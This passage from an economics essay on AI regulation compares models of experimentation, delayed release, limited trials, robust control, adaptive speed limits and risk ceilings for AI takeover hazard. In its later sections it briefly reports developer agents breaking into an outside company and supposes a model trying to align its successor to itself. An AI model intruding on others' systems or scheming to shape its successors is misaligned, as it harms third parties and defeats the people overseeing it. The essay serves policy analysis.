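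Now suppose growth above 12 would cause a catastrophe. If the government relaxes restraint and b is 1.5, growth will average 9, and noise above 3 will push it past 12. The overall chance of catastrophe from relaxing restraint is 1 in 16. If the government tightens restraint, growth can't exceed 9. The two experiments are equally informative, but only relaxing restraint risks a catastrophe, so a government that wants to learn the policy effect should usually experiment by tightening.

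This works because growth responds linearly to restraint. If AI starts to speed up its own development once growth passes some level, tests under more restraint will not show what would happen under less. Such tests also reveal little about the harms AI causes when people use it, so some people want to deploy AI to learn about them.

A government can reduce the danger further by experimenting on a small scale. It could apply an audit rule to a random half of the developers above some size, or start a reporting requirement on different dates for different developers, and compare the groups. There are only a few leading developers, though, so luck would strongly affect the comparison. Companies under the rule may also lose staff and customers to the others, which would make the policy look more effective than it would be if it covered everyone. Short trials can also miss slower effects. For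 example, a three-month limit on compute would show whether developers comply, but not how soon they would find algorithms that need less of it.

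## Slow adoption or deploy in order to learn about harm

A government that relaxes a compute limit as an experiment can usually tighten it again, but it can't recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to value waiting for more information before taking an irreversible step. People who apply this idea to AI disagree about whether waiting would provide any new information.

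### The value of waiting

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model. There is an 80% chance that the model is harmless, in which case publication is worth 10 a year for ten years. Otherwise publication costs society 20 a year. The expected value of publishing now is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.

A planner who works with the mean expects a benefit of 4 a year and allows publication at once. But suppose researchers will find out within a year whether the model is harmful. A government that waits can then allow publication only if the model is harmless, for the remaining nine years:

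0.8 × 90 = 72.

Waiting gives up a year of benefits but is still worth 32 more than publishing now. This depends on publication being permanent. If the government could withdraw the model after a year, publishing now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76, and waiting would be a mistake. It also depends on researchers learning something during the year. If they would learn nothing, waiting would be worth only 36.

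The OECD uses *quasi-option value* to mean the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step. In the example this is 72 − 36 = 36. The idea comes from two papers. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied the development of wilderness, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that a certainty-equivalent planner takes irreversible steps too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral and so cares only about the average result, like the planner in the example.

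Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory of company investment in a 1994 book, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) examines how the two theories are related. Dixit and Pindyck compare waiting with acting now, so their option value here is 32. This is 4 less than the quasi-option value because the government gives up an expected benefit of 4 during the year of delay.

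Waiting can be worthwhile even if the year's research might not settle the question. If the chance that it does is q, waiting is worth 36 + 36q, which is more than 40 when q is above one in nine. However, the early proofs cover only all-or-nothing decisions and benefits proportional to the investment. When a planner can invest any amount and the benefits are nonlinear, the prospect of learning doesn't always favour holding back.

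### If news comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it is, the disaster strikes at a random date and damages every sector using the technology in proportion to the technology's quality. Some of those sectors can't switch back.

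Society learns only by watching the calendar. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, and this happens equally fast whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. A sector should adopt when

α × Q_N − Q_O > μ × λ × η × [ Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N) ].

The left side is what the sector gains this year, where Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck, where μ is the probability that the new technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which the disaster arrives if there is one, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracketed terms add up what a stuck sector loses from then on, which is the output of the old technology plus the damage δ in excess of what the new technology produces. The discount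 rate is ρ, and the growth rates of the old and new technologies are g_O and g_N.

If every sector could switch back, η and the right side would both be zero, and each sector should adopt as soon as the new technology is more productive. Irreversible damage is therefore the only reason to delay in this model.

Faster growth increases this year's gain but makes permanent damage much worse, because the damage grows with the technology. At a discount rate of 4%, the formula multiplies a stuck sector's net damage by about 71 if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and by 500 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth also makes a short delay less important, since most of the benefits lie far in the future.

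Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance of disaster, which would strike after 20 years on average. Half of all sectors would be unable to stop using the technology, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years for the slower-growing technology and almost 60 for the faster-growing one. Their condition implies that adoption of the faster-growing technology should start earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18. But at about year 40, when every sector should be using the slower-growing technology, only about 37% should be using the faster-growing one.

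The paradox holds only when the damage exceeds what the technology produces. In sectors where the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster. The model also doesn't work when growth exceeds the discount rate, because the discounted benefits would be infinite. Its dates are therefore of little use for AI that automates most research within a few years, but the warning about permanent damage doesn't depend on them.

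Companies would adopt too early, because they count only the damage they bear themselves. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that companies there ignore would correct this. A single tax for all sectors often would not, because it can't change the order in which they adopt. For example, if disinformation is profitable for social media companies, they may adopt first when they should adopt last. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the government can always improve on doing nothing by letting low-damage sectors adopt freely and making the others wait until a set date.

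### If only use brings news

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering that AI is harmful equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so it is zero if nobody uses AI.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, along with damage of 3 per period if AI is harmful. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below one third. If the chance is 40%, full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. But it also reveals for certain whether AI is harmful, so the government can continue into the second period only if AI is safe. The second period is therefore worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which brings the total to 0.4. In this example, a pessimistic government should adopt AI at once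 to find out whether it is harmful.

In general, full adoption is worthwhile when the chance of harm is below

(1 + w) × B / (D + w × B),

where B is the benefit, D the damage and w the weight on the second period. Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoffs give a plus. In the example, with equal weight on both periods, the limit rises from one third to one half.

Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, learning about harm makes optimists adopt AI more slowly and can make mild pessimists adopt it faster. In the same example, a government that puts the chance of harm at 25% would adopt AI everywhere without learning, but with learning it should adopt it in three quarters of the economy. At 35%, it should start with slightly under half of the economy rather than none. At 40%, it should not adopt AI at all, because too much of what it might learn would come too late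 to use.

When adoption is reversible and researchers can discover harm in a laboratory, the chance to learn about harm is no reason to speed up or slow down adoption. Gans sees a place for such testing, as with medicines and building materials, but thinks it works less well when the harm depends on how people behave. His examples in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, are misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers, all serious harms that governments can respond to after seeing them. He mostly sets aside catastrophic risk, where the disaster itself might be the first clear evidence of harm.

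### A trial before approval

A government can allow a trial of an AI system as a middle course between keeping it from everyone and releasing it to everyone. João Guerreiro, Sérgio Rebelo and Pedro Teles have studied this option in successive versions of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The 2023 version found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and favoured combining tests with liability for developers. The 2026 version finds that liability fails when developers are more optimistic than society, and that trials followed by a decision on approval can achieve the best outcome.

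In the 2026 model, a developer can release an AI system to some users in the first period and to everyone in the second. The chance that the trial produces information rises steeply with the first users and then levels off. Suppose a trial on a share x of the population reveals the truth with probability √x. Let the benefit again be 1 and the chance of harm 40%, but let the damage be 5. Each period of full use then has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1. If the two periods count equally, the trial is worth

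−x + 0.6 × √x.

This is largest at x = 0.09, where it equals 0.09. Full release would be worth −0.4. If discovery rose in proportion to use, as Gans assumes, the best choice would be no release. So the case for small trials depends on how much the first users reveal. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, Gans recommended small-scale experiments over a pause, although the best choice in his model with reversible adoption is always full adoption or none.

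A developer who bears none of the damage would release the system to everyone at once. Making the developer pay for the damage doesn't help if it is too optimistic. If it thinks the chance of harm is only 10%, it expects to pay 0.5 in damages for each user and can charge that user 1, so it still releases to everyone. A regulator could adjust the tax for each developer's beliefs, but developers would then have a reason to misreport them. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because the regulator sets it from its own estimate of the danger. Every developer that wants to sell more stops at the limit. After this limited trial, the regulator approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it.

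Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. The regulator then runs no trials, allowing anything with a positive expected value and forbidding the rest. This leaves out Henry's concern because it ignores both the harm that continues in the second period and the value of withholding release from the remaining users. The other two models are better guides for permanent steps.

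### Which assumptions fit AI

| | Acemoglu and Lensman | Gans | Guerreiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces information | Time | Use, in proportion to its extent | Use, with the first users revealing most |
| What can be reversed | Adoption in some sectors, by chance | All adoption or none, as separate cases | All releases, in the main model |
| Who bears the harm | Society, with companies counting only part | Society, with a planner deciding for everyone | Mostly the public, with developers counting little or none |
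| Best policy | Adopt gradually, with the least dangerous sectors first | Adopt early if reversible; otherwise adopt partly or not at all | Run a limited trial, then approve or withdraw |

The models differ most in how they treat information. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer in 2025 that he took the risks seriously but that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are evidence that shipping is not the only way to learn. Its researchers did not need a wider release to measure the speed-up there, though they were measuring the pace of AI rather than its harms.

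METR also didn't learn it just by letting time pass. At the rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a quiet year lowers the chance of disaster only from 20% to about 19%. If an evaluation that would detect a real danger 56% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls from 20% to 10%. A pause with outside evaluators in the laboratories could therefore be far more useful than the same pause without them. A pause can also give safety researchers time to reduce the danger, but Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that this works only if their research is productive enough. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from time and learning from use in one model.

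Developers have also started to use limited trials. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues say it is exactly the kind of trial their model predicts, and recall that people often found the idea implausible when they first presented it. Glasswing shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a model to learn about its risks, but the trial may still have been too large, since in Guerreiro and colleagues' model developers left to themselves test on too many people. A trial may also miss the most important harms. If the developer chooses users it trusts, it will learn little about what criminals would do with the model, and a few months may be too short for effects on schools or jobs to appear.

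Whether a release can be reversed depends partly on how the developer makes it. A company can switch off a model that it keeps on its own servers, but it can't recall weights it has published. Cutting off access is also easier than changing the habits and institutions that have formed around a model. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning. Governments can make reversal easier in advance. Gans proposes funding several different approaches to building AI, so that an alternative exists if the dominant one proves harmful. Until such alternatives exist, a trial is safest where few people would come to depend on the system.

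All three models assume that a system does no harm if nobody has adopted it. Events in 2026 have made that assumption hard to defend. In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company. A developer can learn a great deal by using its systems internally, but doing so may harm outsiders who never agreed to the risk. Developers also have a reason to move work in-house if the government regulates only what they sell. A rule that requires a limited trial before approval should therefore apply as soon as a developer gives a system access to the internet or uses it for AI research, even if the public can't use it yet.

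## Set limits that hold in the worst case

The planners so far have all needed probabilities, such as an even chance that the policy effect b is 0.5 or 1.5. For AI, often nobody can defend those numbers. Engineers can design a bridge to survive a chosen worst storm without knowing exactly how often such storms come. In robust control, the planner similarly lists the possibilities it can't rule out and chooses the policy whose worst result among them is least bad.

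### The smallest worst loss

Suppose the government knows only that b lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Leaving out noise, it solves

min over u of [ max over b of (4 − b × u)² ].

For any restraint u, the largest loss comes at one end of the range of b. If b is 0.5, growth exceeds the target by 4 − 0.5u. If b is 1.5, growth falls short of it by 1.5u − 4. More restraint reduces the overshoot and increases the shortfall, so the worst loss is smallest where the two are equal, at u = 4. Growth then misses the target by 2 at either end, for a loss of 4.

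Brainard's cautious planner chose 3.2, which has a lower average loss if the two ends are equally likely but a worst-case loss of 5.76. The worst-case planner therefore restrains AI more than the cautious one. If growth above the target is four times as bad as growth below it, the worst-case planner's choice rises to 4.8, compared with about 4.3 for a planner who minimizes average loss.

*Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) describes a planner who has one model of the economy but doesn't fully trust it, and so wants a rule that works well across a set of models close to it. *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2002) connects this to an older theory of choice in which people hold several probability distributions and judge each action by the one under which it does worst.

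The calculation works like a game against an imaginary opponent who distorts the model to hurt the planner. Something has to limit the opponent, or the planner would fear everything. One way is to charge the opponent for large distortions. Suppose b is known to be 1 and restraint has a cost of u², so that without any distortion the government chooses u = 2, half the excess it forecasts. Now let the opponent add w to growth at a price of 2w²:

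u² + (4 − u + w)² − 2w².

The opponent's best choice is w = 4 − u, and the government's best reply is u = 2.67. This is half of 5.33, the excess the government would forecast if it took the opponent's distortion of 1.33 as given. The government still removes half the forecast excess, and only the forecast has changed. Hansen and Sargent showed in their paper on certainty equivalence that this is generally true when the loss is quadratic and the dynamics are linear. In such cases, ministers who distrust their model could keep their rule and ask the forecasters for a suitably pessimistic forecast.

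### Which worst cases to admit

An obvious objection is that the answer depends on which worst cases the planner admits. In the running example, keep the highest possible b at 1.5 and lower the other end of the range:

| Lowest possible b | Best restraint | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 12.25 |
| 0 | Anything from 0 to 5.33 | 16 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 16 |

When planning for the worst case, a government that fears its policy is weak will at first use more of it. But once the government accepts that restraint might do slightly more harm than good, the best choice is no restraint, however unlikely that harm is. A planner who averages over the possibilities would hardly react to a one-in-a-thousand chance that b is −0.1. So someone who wants no restraint only has to persuade the government to include one scenario in which restraint backfires because developers move abroad.

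In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent reply that the planner should use the data to decide how much error to guard against. The planner can drop any model whose predictions differ so much from the planner's own that the historical record would have exposed it. They measure how hard two models are to tell apart by the *detection error probability*, the chance that a statistician with the available data would pick the wrong one.

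Suppose restraint of 4 has been in force and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Growth averages 6 if b is 1 and 8 if b is 0.5. A statistician would confuse the two 31% of the time after one year, 16% after four years, and 2% after sixteen. A government that worries about any model it would confuse with its own at least 10% of the time should still guard against b = 0.5 after four years, but not after sixteen.

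This is a good reply for a central bank with decades of data, but governments that have never restrained AI can't use their own history to shorten the list, because the detection error stays at 50% while u = 0. They would need evidence from trials or other industries. Until they have it, they should publish the range they assume and say how much wider it would have to be to reverse the policy.

### A speed limit for a developer that knows more

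Koh and Sanguanmoo seek protection against a different uncertainty, about what a developer has learned and what it wants. In their model, a technology is either good or dangerous, and its level can only rise. Society can learn which it is by raising the level, by letting time pass, or both. What society learns from one can depend on the other, as when a side effect appears only after people have used a product for long enough.

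For example, suppose the technology has a 40% chance of being dangerous. A year at full scale is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is dangerous, and a year at one-tenth scale is worth a tenth as much. A year at one-tenth scale is just enough to reveal whether the technology is dangerous, and nobody learns anything without using it. Going straight to full scale has an expected value of −4 over two years. Starting at one-tenth scale has an expected value of −0.2 in the first year. In the second year, society goes to full scale if the technology is good (0.6 × 10 = 6) and is stuck at one-tenth scale if it is dangerous (0.4 × −2 = −0.8), so the two-year total is 5.

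A regulator who ran the company would follow this plan, but the developer might not. If the developer keeps all the gains and bears only a tenth of the damage, it expects 10.4 from going straight to full scale and about 6.4 from starting small. It may also have run private tests that the regulator doesn't know about.

The *adaptive speed limit* turns the regulator's plan into a cap on the developer. The cap is one tenth of full scale this year. Next year it rises to full scale if the news is good and stays at one tenth otherwise. There are no taxes or subsidies below the cap, and the penalty for exceeding it is so large that no developer would.

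Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other policy, including any system of taxes, gives society a better guarantee than the cap across everything the developer might know and every preference they allow. The developer might know no more than the regulator, in which case no policy can beat the regulator's own plan. No policy can therefore guarantee more than 5 in the example. The harder part of the proof shows that the cap always achieves at least this much.

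A developer under the cap can depart from the plan only by going slower, and the model assumes that the developer is at least as willing to take risks as society is. In the example, the developer would avoid a year at full scale only if it thought the chance of danger was above 83%, while society would want to avoid it above 33%. So whenever the developer holds back because of bad news, society gains. The developer may also hold back to see what happens in the next year, and much of the proof goes into showing that society gains from this too. A developer that privately puts the chance of danger at 50% will still go up to the cap, which is bad for society, but the regulator didn't have that information and would have done the same.

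Taxes do worse because the same rate has to suit every developer. A fixed yearly tax on scale has to be above about 3.1 to stop the reckless developer from going straight to full scale. But another developer might receive only a tenth of the gains and bear a tenth of the damage. It would expect just 0.5 from the regulator's plan, so any rate above about 0.7 would make it give up, and society would lose the whole 5.

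The guarantee holds whatever the developer knows or wants, but only if the regulator has the right prior probability of danger. If the true chance is 80% instead of 40%, the plan in the example has an expected value of −1, which is worse than a ban. The model also assumes that there is only one developer, and that the regulator can see the developer's level and enforce the cap. Irreversibility matters too, because a developer that could withdraw a dangerous system would have less reason to start small.

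Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the cap should be. In June 2026 they wrote that a well-known 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A cap that adapts to news is designed for such events, because the regulator doesn't need to have judged the risk correctly beforehand.

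### A ceiling on danger and a deadline for delay

In Gan's model, the unknown is how much protection a month of safety research provides. He starts from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, which suggests limiting the existential risk from each leading company to, for example, 1% a month. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. These figures suggest promising to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling and to delay no milestone by more than twelve months.

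Gan models the period from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period, and the hazard is

hazard = [ h(F) + k(F) × f ] × e^(−S),

where f is the speed at which capability rises and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the state hazard, the danger that accrues with each month of operating AI at capability F. The term k(F) is the step hazard, the danger that accrues with each advance. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds to the total state hazard. Safety knowledge reduces both, and each addition of 0.69 to S halves them.

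At full speed, a company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Research also speeds up as AI improves, so capability rises slowly for a year and then covers the upper half of its range in the last three months. Three quarters of the danger comes in those three months. A month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Moving every chip to safety research gives it twenty times the compute but makes it only 2.74 times as fast.

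#### The knowledge that no schedule can avoid

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times Gan's ceiling of 0.0492. Knowledge has to cut it by that factor:

e^S ≥ 57, so S ≥ 4.05, or about 5.8 halvings.

Even with all compute in safety research, S grows by at most 0.236 a month. A halving therefore takes at least 2.9 months, and meeting the whole requirement takes at least 17.2 months, however pauses and research are arranged.

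Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. If the productivity of safety research is only *a* times Gan's fitted value, the minimum time needed to meet the ceiling becomes 17.2/*a* months, which exceeds 30 when *a* is below 0.57. A regulator that can't rule out productivity this low can't promise both the ceiling and the deadline, whatever rule it writes.

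Even 0.57 is optimistic, because it leaves no compute for building the AI. Gan therefore finds a policy that works, which he calls *learn-then-replay*. For twelve months the company puts all its compute into safety research and capability stands still. It then follows the original full-speed path, a year late. By then it has four times as much compute, so the capability research that took half its compute on the original path takes only an eighth. The other seven eighths go to safety research, with none left for serving customers, until development ends at month 30.

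Moving at full speed adds step hazard, which equals the state hazard at the last milestone, so the company needs one more halving of the hazard. This brings the required S to 4.74. If productivity is 0.69 times the fitted value, the year of learning provides 1.96 and the replay provides 2.78, which together just meet the requirement.

| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can it keep both promises? | Five-year services lost | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity |
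|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of learning | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of learning | 4.1% | 8% |

At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, assuming the fitted productivity. Under the same assumption, learn-then-replay with a full year of learning would reduce it to 2%, so comparing 75% with 8% understates the benefit. However, the loss to customers is much larger over a shorter period. The twelve-month version gives up everything they would have received in the first two years, and the other version gives up about half.

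#### How much weight the numbers can bear

The AI Futures Project supplied the main inputs: 18 months of development at full speed, a 75% chance of takeover, and about 40% under a good system of risk assessment. It offered these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to the 40% figure by treating the assessment regime as a twelve-month pause, so the fitted value rests on a judgement rather than a measurement. The paper is a preprint, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, though he says he checked all the output.

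Some results depend less on these inputs than one might expect. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 5% instead of 75%, and the ceiling falls in proportion, the bounds are still 0.57 and 0.69. With 36 months of development instead of 18, they fall to 0.50 and 0.59, although the twelve-month version then reduces five-year services by 43%.

The most important assumption is that lessons from today's models protect against much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge doesn't carry over to the stronger models, learn-then-replay needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity. A regulator would then need evidence that safety research works better than the AI Futures Project's example implies.

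A monthly ceiling also limits the total risk only loosely. Thirty months at a hazard of 0.0492 a month would give a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay does much better because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the period. A limit on the total risk would be closer to what people care about, but Gan notes that the same arithmetic about deadlines would apply to it. Even 1% a month is an enormous risk by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project contrasts it with the US aviation regulator's limit for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

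### Fix the shares or fix the danger

Instead of capping danger, a government could fix how companies use their compute. The AI Futures Project's example requires at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Gan compares the choice between these policies to the one analyzed in Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), a classic paper on regulation under uncertainty. A pollution tax fixes what companies pay per tonne but leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a quota fixes the amount but leaves the cost uncertain. Similarly, fixed compute shares determine when AI arrives but let the danger vary with the productivity of safety research, whereas a ceiling fixes the monthly danger and lets the arrival dates vary.

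Gan simulated both at several levels of productivity. The fixed shares, 7.7% for capability research and 25% for safety, delay AI by exactly a year. At each productivity level, he adjusted the hazards so that full speed still gave a 75% chance of catastrophe.

| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the ceiling | Chance of catastrophe under the ceiling | Delay under fixed shares | Chance of catastrophe under fixed shares |
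|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 65% | 12 months | 16% |
| 0.5 | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| 0.25 | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |

The ceiling does surprisingly badly, and with weak research it is worse than no policy at all. It keeps the monthly hazard low, but for so many months that the total hazard rises. It does poorly even at a productivity of 1 because the simulated company changes nothing until it reaches the ceiling, at about month 13, and only then moves compute to safety research. The company starts at once under both fixed shares and learn-then-replay, and learn-then-replay keeps the same ceiling with a 2% chance of catastrophe. A cap on danger therefore needs companies, or a regulator, to plan ahead.

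The 82% and 95% also depend on Gan adjusting the hazards when he halves productivity. If he leaves them unchanged, the chance of catastrophe is 93.5% at full speed and 88.1% with the ceiling. The delay is then almost 33 months, so the ceiling still misses the deadline.

The AI Futures Project prefers limits on danger, if assessors can apply them well. It argues that fixed shares add most of the extra time early, when AI is still weak, although time is worth more later, when AI can help with safety research. Gan's simulations partly support this. When safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, or grows with the amount of compute, a limit on danger reduces risk slightly more than fixed shares do. When research stays equally productive and its lessons carry over, fixed shares reduce risk more because they allow more early research. The choice between the two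 rules therefore depends partly on how much advanced AI will help make later systems safe.

A limit on danger also rewards more kinds of caution than fixed shares do. If a company catches a model trying to align the next model to itself, fixed shares give the company no extra reason to withdraw that model. Under a danger limit, leaving the model in use would raise the company's assessed risk. The company would also benefit from designs that are slower but easier to monitor.

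But someone has to assess the risk, and assessors can be wrong, companies will lobby them, and a government could use them to punish a company it dislikes. Compute shares are easier to audit, and they apply to every company equally. Auditors would still struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the AI Futures Project suggests making companies publish the results of all work done with their safety compute. A company that used it for capability research would then have to share the results with its competitors.

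Weitzman argued that regulators should limit pollution with a quota when the harm from one more tonne rises more steeply than the cost of one more cut. By the same reasoning, whether an AI policy should fix dates or fix the level of danger depends on what would happen after a year's delay. A government should fix the dates if being overtaken by a rival would be a disaster, but if the rival would slow down too, it should fix the level of danger and let the dates vary.

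It may be possible to limit both the delay and the hazard. Gan found one set of shares (about 8% for capability research, 50% for safety and 42% for customers) that kept the delay under twelve months and the hazard below 0.50 a month in all ten versions of safety research he tried. But that hazard limit is very loose, because a month at 0.50 means a 39% chance of catastrophe.

### Limits that their makers will keep

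A worst-case limit gives no protection if the regulator drops it when the worst case arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for a time-consistent rule, meaning one the regulator would still want to follow whatever has happened so far, even if the developer has done something unexpected.

They describe three ways a rule can fail this test. A developer that expects the regulator to give in may change its behaviour now to get a softer rule later. The regulator may learn enough about the developer to rule out the worst case the rule was based on. Or the technology may reach a level at which the regulator no longer gains by following through.

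Their second theorem states that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee. They first show that every policy with this guarantee must have the same cap and must not penalise a developer for going up to it. Such a policy could still include subsidies.

Suppose the regulator promises a developer a subsidy of 1 for reaching full scale in a year when the cap allows it. The developer again receives a tenth of the gains and bears a tenth of the damage, and it has privately learned that the chance of danger is 50%. It expects to lose 0.5 at full scale, so without the subsidy it would hold back. With the subsidy it goes ahead, and society's expected loss is 5. When the time comes, the regulator would rather cancel the payment. Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this reasoning backwards from the last period and find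 that only the plain cap is left.

Robust control has a related difficulty, because a planner who recalculates the worst case every year may end up guarding against a different one than at the start. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006) found in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* that sequential and non-sequential versions of the theory lead to the same decision rules, which they call dynamically consistent "in a useful sense".

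Anthropic's safety policy shows how a pledge can fail. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it removed that promise and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company that pauses alone loses customers and researchers while its rivals keep developing, so Anthropic had the least incentive to keep its pledge when the pledge was most likely to apply. The new condition is easier to keep, but it removes the protection when the race is close. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem doesn't cover this case because it concerns a regulator with power over a single developer, whereas Anthropic was trying to bind itself.

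Governments that adopt Gan's ceiling could end up in the same position. His regulator commits to the ceiling before it knows how productive safety research is, and the model assumes that the regulator keeps that commitment. If productivity is half the fitted value, the simulated ceiling delays AI by about two years, but the rival catches up after one. The government will then have to break one of its promises, and developers who expect it to give up the ceiling have less reason to prepare for the ceiling.

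The AI Futures Project openly allows for the United States to speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It also warns against waiting until the Automated Coder arrives to impose limits. The government might change its mind before then, or might agree that the milestone has passed only after AI has reached more dangerous ones. Starting earlier with moderate limits would set a precedent and give officials practice. A government that expects to abandon its ceiling once a rival is six months behind should write that condition into the rule, so that developers and other countries can plan for what it will do.

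## Whether slowing AI lowers the total risk

In Gan's simulations, a ceiling that kept the danger low each month still left a high chance of catastrophe, because it stretched development over so many months. A government that slows AI could therefore raise or lower the total risk, depending on where the danger comes from and what researchers do with the extra time.

### Catastrophes that the planner can make less likely

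Environmental economists have worked on a similar problem since 1976, when Maureen Cropper published a model of a society whose pollution can trigger a catastrophe. The best policy depends on whether the society can influence the chance of catastrophe.

Suppose a society can take a benefit of 1 from AI this year or wait and take 1.1 next year, and everything after that is worth 10. At the end of this year there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that destroys whatever was still to come. If the society can't affect that chance, then

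taking the benefit now = 1 + 0.85 × 10 = 9.5

waiting = 0.85 × (1.1 + 10) = 9.4.

A danger that depends only on time works like a higher discount rate, so the society should hurry, since it may not exist next year. But suppose the danger depends on policy and exists only if the society uses AI this year, before safety tests are complete. Waiting is then worth 1.1 + 10 = 11.1, so the society should wait.

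Most real dangers combine the two. Harry Clarke and William Reed found in 1994 that the threat of an irreversible collapse could make the best policy either more or less cautious. In 2011 Stephen Polasky, Aart de Zeeuw and Florian Wagener worked out when the answer is clear. The planner should use a resource faster if the catastrophe would destroy all of it and the planner can't affect the probability. The planner should be more careful if the catastrophe would only slow the resource's later growth and the planner can affect the probability. There is no general answer when the planner can affect the probability and the catastrophe would destroy the whole resource, which is the case most like an AI takeover. Whether to slow AI therefore depends on the numbers as well as the theory.

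In Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger's 2014 model, the climate has a tipping point at an unknown temperature. Once the world has reached a temperature without tipping, the planner knows that temperature is safe, so only further warming is dangerous. The possibility of tipping lowered the best peak temperature by up to half a degree. In AI policy terms, this is a pure step hazard, and a pause has no danger of its own. Clarke and Reed's pollution is instead a state hazard, which lasts as long as the pollution does.

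### Why slower can be more dangerous

AI probably has both kinds of hazard. Gan adds them up over levels of capability rather than over months:

total hazard = sum of (state hazard × months spent at each level) + sum of step hazards.

Speed appears only in the first term. Suppose a developer passes through three levels with state hazards of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 a month, and entering each level adds 0.03. If it spends three months at each level, the total hazard is 0.21 from the time spent there plus 0.09 from the steps, or 0.30. A total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so the chance of catastrophe is 26%. If it spends six months at each level and nobody learns anything useful, the total is 0.51 and the chance is 40%. If it stays at the third level forever and the hazard never falls, catastrophe is eventually certain.

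*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes this argument for technology in general. Faster development means less time at each dangerous level. It also makes people richer sooner, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

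Suppose the yearly hazard rises steadily from zero to 1% over 30 years of normal growth and falls back to zero over the next 30. The yearly hazards add up to 0.30. If growth doubles, society goes through the same curve in half the time and the total is 0.15, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 26% to 14%. After ten years, the faster society faces twice the yearly hazard of the slower one, although it is more likely to survive in the long run.

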